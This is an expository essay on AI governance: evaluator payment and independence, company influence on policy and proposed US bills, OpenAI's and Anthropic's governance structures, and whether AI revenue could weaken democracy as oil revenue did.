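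| | AEF-1 | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the company pay its evaluator directly? | Yes, if the evaluator discloses it | Yes for now, with disclosure | No, only through a compulsory common fund |
| Does the company lose the power to choose? | No | No, but standard terms limit shopping | Yes |
| May the fee depend on the result? | No | No | No |
| What about people who own shares in the company? | They stand aside, as do people whose immediate family own shares | Lead auditors may own none directly, and others must disclose theirs | The same as AEF-1 |

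Disclosure can make readers wary, but the evaluator still has the same income to lose. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and would stop an evaluator from depending heavily on one client. They note that other professions cap one client's share at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's yearly fees. An evaluator with equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15 per cent, and there may not be seven frontier companies willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of client.

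They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards replacing client payment, but did not recommend a particular replacement. They find insurers promising, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has little reason to pay for research into disasters whose damage would far exceed that limit. Insurers also compete for customers, and an AI company could prefer one that sends lenient evaluators.

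Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make AI companies pay into a fund. Evaluators would bid for each job by describing the tests they would run and the evidence they would need. The fund's administrator would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, then choose and pay the evaluator. The company could object if it documented a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for finding more faults. This is probably wise, because Laffont and Tirole's bonus for bad news works only if the overseer can't invent the bad news, and experts can reasonably disagree about what an AI model's odd behaviour means.

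Under pooled payment, a company would still control access. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose an arbitrator who could settle disputes over evidence and order a company to hand it over. They would also let an evaluator report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to draw an unfavourable inference when a company refuses access without good reason. A company would then gain much less by withholding a damaging file.

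The fund would need to be compulsory. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about removed posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board will eventually need more, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that Meta is its only funder.

Most of the bodies in Kalkar and colleagues' plan don't exist yet, and whoever appointed the fund's administrator would gain influence over every evaluation. They model the fund partly on the American audit board that the House voted to abolish in 2025, so a law may not protect the fund for long.

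These ideas would be fairly easy to test directly, because two evaluators can examine the same version of a model at the same time. If the company paid one and a common fund paid the other, any consistent difference in their findings would be evidence that the source of payment matters, as it was when Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds.

### Two opposite fears about AI rules

Companies may also influence the people who write the rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about this in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and experts from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

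| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Funding academics and supplying them with computing power | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing only what helps | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

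One interviewee, who had worked in Congress, said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than legislators do. Two others brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from European rules, which would have benefited the company.

These counts record what experts noticed and don't measure how much any channel changed policy. The researchers didn't choose the experts at random, and they showed each of them a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a clear account of the public interest, but the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation and would have struggled to agree on such an account. Most did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues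 caution against concluding that they had.

Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed Stigler's concern that large companies would use rules to keep out rivals, and one of them doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier when training a model already cost a billion dollars. But the former congressional staffer described how a company might seek both weak rules for itself and a barrier to rivals. It could ask Congress to require what it already does, so that only its competitors would have to spend money to comply.

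In late 2026 Anthropic faced both accusations. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government would have to prove this in court before blocking a model, evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

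The thresholds matter as much as the enforcement, because an evaluator who looks only for disasters on that scale will not report the more common harms that Kalkar and colleagues worry about. Choosing what counts as a risk is the kind of agenda-setting that Wei's interviewees named most often.

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, and Amodei replied then that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that it had supported a California law exempting companies with revenue below $500 million.

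An exemption like that addresses much of the objection. A $10 million evaluation would cost 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Exempting the smaller company protects it until it grows past the threshold. According to Axios, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their support makes it less likely that Amodei was trying to hold back those two companies, though all the leading companies could gain from rules that delayed newcomers.

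Neither the leaked bill nor the November plan had become law by early December, so they were at most attempts at capture. If Congress passes something similar, investigators could compare the final text with the companies' drafts and ask what each change did for the public.

### Who would hire the evaluators

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, commits companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary. Three stronger proposals were before Congress in early December. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

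The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A company would then neither choose its evaluator nor be its paying client. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, so a developer would gain less from an evaluator who overlooked a fault.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company that failed to get approval couldn't switch to another regulator, as Countrywide did. But the regulator would need test results, and if the company hired and paid the testers, it would have the same leverage over them that Countrywide had over its regulator.

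Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private evaluators. In the July 2026 version that Kalkar and colleagues describe, organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess very large developers every six months. Licensing keeps out unqualified evaluators, and the risk of losing a licence discourages leniency. But a developer can still favour the most lenient licensed evaluator unless the law also stops it from choosing and paying its evaluators. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, which would leave evaluators more room for judgement and therefore for bias.

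Another federal draft, from June, would have protected licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection might attract more evaluators to a new profession, but it would also reduce their legal risk from writing a careless or lenient report.

Illinois has gone further than Congress. From 2028 it will require large developers to be audited yearly by people who are "competent" and "financially independent" of them. The effect will depend on whether an auditor whom the developer hires and pays can count as financially independent. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

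### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Even a good evaluation achieves little unless someone in the company will act on it. At OpenAI in 2023, that was the job of a non-profit board, which controlled the business that built ChatGPT. The board had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors, and its independent directors owned no shares in the business.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave few details. Greg Brockman, who lost his post as chairman, resigned the same day.

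By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

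OpenAI's directors had the formal right to dismiss Altman, but the staff could put pressure on them without offering money. The directors cared about the mission, and by quitting, the staff could wreck the organisation that was supposed to carry it out. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat to quit believable, because employees could leave without damaging their careers.

Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. But they may also have admired Altman, feared for their work or distrusted a board that wouldn't explain itself. We can't tell from the letter how much each motive counted.

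The episode also does not prove that the public was harmed. The law firm WilmerHale completed a review of Altman's dismissal in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. If those findings are right, the staff may have reversed the board's mistake. However, the new board had commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary.

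The directors had been poorly informed even before the crisis. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Altman already had much of the real authority. A board in that position struggles to collect the evidence that might persuade employees to stay.

### A guardian with $130 billion at stake

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them.

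The foundation therefore gets richer when the company it oversees succeeds. When the company was worth $500 billion, a safety delay that cut its value by 1 per cent would have cost the foundation $1.3 billion on paper.

The case for the foundation's stake in OpenAI is strong. The stake funds the foundation's work, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to medical research and to protection against risks from AI. A large owner also has good reason to study the company closely and to challenge executives who waste money or hide bad news. Bebchuk and Fried complained that ordinary directors owned too little to care. The foundation also has a financial reason to prevent an accident that would ruin OpenAI, because its shares would lose their value.

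A shareholder can't lose more than the shares are worth, but an accident can cost the public more than the whole company is worth. Suppose delaying a model's release would cost the company $5 billion and the public nothing. Releasing it now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would destroy the $500 billion company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected loss from the accident is then $0.5 billion for the company and $10 billion for the public. An overseer who considered only the value of the shares would release the model now, even though waiting would be better for the public.

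OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California address this conflict. They require the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and they let a foundation committee halt a release. These measures are useful, but directors can still see what a delay would cost the foundation. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so few people had the sole job of looking after the mission.

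The foundation might be able to reduce the conflict without giving up control. It owns only about a quarter of the shares but appoints the directors, so its control must come from special rights. In principle, it could gradually sell shares and spend the money on its mission, which would leave it with less to lose from each delay.

### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. A delay that lowered the share price would not cost them money the way it would cost OpenAI's foundation.

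The trust's main power is to choose the directors who can dismiss the chief executive. On almost all other matters, Anthropic's seven co-founders can outvote all other shareholders combined, because a company they own holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. Fortune described this structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

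The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and can do so without losing that vote. They would then have less money at stake but the same control, which would last until fewer than three of them had remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so the trustees' independence depends partly on who can amend it.

Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so they have less to gain from a risky release, but they may also have less reason to spend long hours learning what the company is doing. They rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them. If the directors they elected dismissed a popular chief executive, most of the staff could threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's staff did when its board, whose independent directors also owned no shares, dismissed its chief executive.

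## States and citizens that depend on income from AI

OpenAI's staff could overrule their board because the company was worth little without them. Citizens have a weaker version of this power over their government. In a democracy, citizens are the principal and the government is their agent, and they can vote it out. The government also needs them between elections because it is funded by taxes on their work and relies on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. If AI systems did most of the work, the government would depend less on citizens and more on whoever ran the AI. Citizens who had lost their wages would depend on payments the government controlled.

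Neither change has gone far. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of America's gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share at about 60 per cent for over a century, but its source also counts some of what self-employed people earn, so the two figures don't show a ten-point fall. Employees' share was also shrinking long before modern AI.

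Governments don't publish a total for the taxes that AI companies pay. In the 2025 fiscal year, personal income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 9 per cent. AI companies could have paid only part of that 9 per cent, though their staff and shareholders also paid some of the personal income tax.

The American government has also sought a direct share of AI sales. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. The government had restricted those sales in April on security grounds, so under the deal it would earn money by deciding that a sale was safe.

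### States that live on oil

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether such income makes countries less democratic, using records from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and allowed for its national income, its earlier score, the size of its Muslim population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait scored an estimated 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

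The damage was greatest in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people begins exporting $10 billion of oil a year. In Ross's model, it loses 0.93 points over five years if its income per person was $800 before the exports began, but 0.16 points if that income was $8,000. Ross found no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Exports of food and other crops did no such harm. This fits the idea that governments neglect people they don't need, because these exports employ many people and bring the state little money. Countries that raised more of their revenue from ordinary taxes were also more democratic, but controlling for taxation reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand democracy.

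This result is hard to apply to AI because Ross counted taxes on company profits among the ordinary taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would therefore look like a normal taxing state in Ross's data, even if those companies employed almost nobody.

### Why country histories gave a different answer

Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. For example, a country with few other industries will depend heavily on its oil exports, and whatever held back those industries may also have held back democracy. One solution is to compare each country with itself before and after it became rich in oil. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect in such a test.

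In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons with data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil hindered democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 45 had been unaffected or helped.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and raised two objections. The first was that the effect couldn't have appeared during most of those two centuries. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil-rich ones.

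The second objection was that Haber and Menaldo had drawn conclusions from the oil countries' histories alone. Suppose the oil countries' average democracy score rises from 2 to 3 while everyone else's rises from 2 to 6. Anyone who looks only at the oil countries will see progress and miss that those countries are now three points behind the rest.

Researchers can easily fool themselves by choosing a dividing date after seeing the data, but Andersen and Ross had a historical reason to expect a change. Their result also held for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990, even when they compared each country with itself over time. However, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of three measures of democracy and freedom.

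Researchers agree more on a narrower claim, that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross (2015) reached this conclusion in a review of the research. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also find substantial evidence for it, though they see no consensus on whether oil harms democracy in general. The evidence on oil is therefore a reasonable guide to how AI revenue might help a dictator stay in power, but a poor reason to expect an established democracy to collapse.

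If Andersen and Ross are right, it also matters who collects the profits from AI. As long as AI companies keep most of the profits, the main danger is the companies' influence over government. A government that took the profits would be in the same position as the oil states after 1980.

### What Norway and Alaska separated

Norway pays the state's oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. Since 2001, its governments have aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected return, which they now put at 3 per cent a year. This separates government spending from each year's oil income and means the government must still raise most of its money from taxpayers. Parliament still controls the fund, because it approves each withdrawal and could abandon the spending rule.

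Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into a fund, and politicians can't spend the fund's principal. Residents have received a yearly dividend from its earnings since 1982, but the constitution doesn't protect the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that this was legal. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising larger dividends and back payments. Alaskans can therefore punish a politician who cuts the dividend, but politicians can also promise larger dividends to win votes.

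Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, credits those institutions with Norway's success and contrasts the country with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has enormous mineral wealth and widespread extreme poverty. A reader objected on the forum LessWrong that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. The objection is fair, but Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

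### From oil to AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work to function. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better. As the need for people's work falls, their deliberate control weakens too, because strikes lose their force and people without wages have less to spend.

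The losses then reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend more on lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Eventually people can't influence what happens to them, and perhaps can't secure food or land. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks and none rebels or deceives anyone.

Drago and Laine think governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten their power. Once AI brings in the money, they argue, a government gains nothing by paying for schools or supporting the unemployed. They expect AI income to weaken the incentive to look after people more than oil income does, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its army and offices.

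| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Governments treat people better when they need their taxes, work or military service | Historical evidence, some of it disputed |
| Income that requires few workers helps autocrats stay in power | Evidence from oil states since about 1980 |
| Governments with such income neglect their people | Mixed evidence from oil states |
| AI replaces most workers, including officials and soldiers | Forecast |
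| Established democracies then stop serving their citizens | Forecast, with little support from oil states |
| People lose control permanently | Forecast, with no precedent |

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show why the evidence in the third row is mixed. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

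Drago and Laine take this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. States might share income from AI for the same reason if their citizens could still revolt. Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear, which is plausible but is another forecast.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about falling wages, they could be wrong about the political effects, which don't follow automatically from the economic ones.

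### Whether votes would be enough

People can vote even if they aren't economically useful. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they receive large sums from the state, and politicians are reluctant to cut these payments. But most workers have parents and expect to grow old, so pensioners have allies among the people who fund their pensions. No democracy has yet had nearly all its citizens living on transfers.

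Courts can order a government to keep its promises, but they rely on officials to carry out their rulings. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections and courts to remain formally in place while politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and advise them on what the law means. Voters would then find it harder to know what to object to.

In a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that institutions can resist economic incentives, but argue that the incentives usually win in the long run. One of their examples is ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could be armed with it, and that elite dominated. Whole infantries later carried iron weapons, and inequality fell. Such examples are suggestive, but they cover centuries, and Drago and Laine chose them because they fit the argument. We can't infer from them whether a modern constitution would last for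 fifty years after most people had stopped working.

Drago and Laine also warn that a country that taxes AI to support its people could fall behind countries that don't. But that support may take a smaller share of output as AI makes the economy grow. If wages are half of a country's output and AI multiplies output by ten, replacing everyone's current wages would take only 5 per cent of the new output. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to bid up the price of land and energy, so the same money might buy less.

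### Who could change the payments

Taxing AI could fund an income for citizens, but as Kulveit and colleagues point out, it would also give the government economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it. Citizens could not put pressure on the government by refusing the payments, as workers do to an employer by striking, because refusing would only save the government money.

| Source of income | Who could reduce it | What citizens could withhold in return |
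|---|---|---|
| Transfers from taxes on AI | The legislature, in any budget | Votes |
| Dividend from a public fund | The legislature or the fund's managers | Votes |
| Dividend with a formula in the constitution | Whoever can amend or reinterpret the constitution | Votes |
| Shares that people own outright | Company directors, or the legislature through taxes | Votes and investment |
| Work done with AI tools | Employers, customers and suppliers of the tools | Votes, work and taxes |

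Equal payments to everyone offer some protection, because an official can't quietly stop a critic's cheque. A governing party could still raise the payments just before an election, or warn voters that its opponents would cut them.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a public fund that would own half of each of the largest American AI companies. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in shares. The fund would then pay a yearly dividend of 5 per cent, or $350 billion, which is slightly more than $1,000 per American. Seven commissioners would manage the fund and use its votes to block harmful company decisions. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

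Fortune (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June supported such a transfer. But a later Congress could reduce the dividend, and a president with a friendly Senate could gradually fill the commission with allies. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises the related worry that seven people would have too much power.

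The fund would also have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's foundation. If a safety delay reduced the companies' value by 1 per cent, the fund would lose $70 billion and next year's dividend would shrink by about $10 a person. That is a small loss, but if the companies lost half their value, it would cost each person $500 a year, and voters might blame the commissioners. This conflict of interest may appeal to AI companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things.

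Giving each citizen shares outright would make the income harder to take away, because a government would have to tax or seize private property instead of just leaving a payment out of the budget. But people who need money may sell their shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A ban on selling would prevent this, but the legislature could later lift it. Shares also don't guarantee influence. If Anthropic's founders keep 50.1 per cent of the vote, its public shareholders will be unable to outvote them.

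In the remedies chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that reforming institutions won't be enough and that people should stay economically necessary for as long as possible. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and models that a small business can adapt using its own knowledge. A government would then still need its citizens' work and taxes. The supplier of the tools could raise prices or cut off access, so people would be safer with models they could run on their own machines.

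This would mostly delay the problem, because Drago and Laine expect that eventually few people will be able to compete with AI. They hope that by then ownership of AI will have spread widely enough for people to live on what they own. If it hasn't, people will have to ask for a share when they can no longer bargain by withholding their work.
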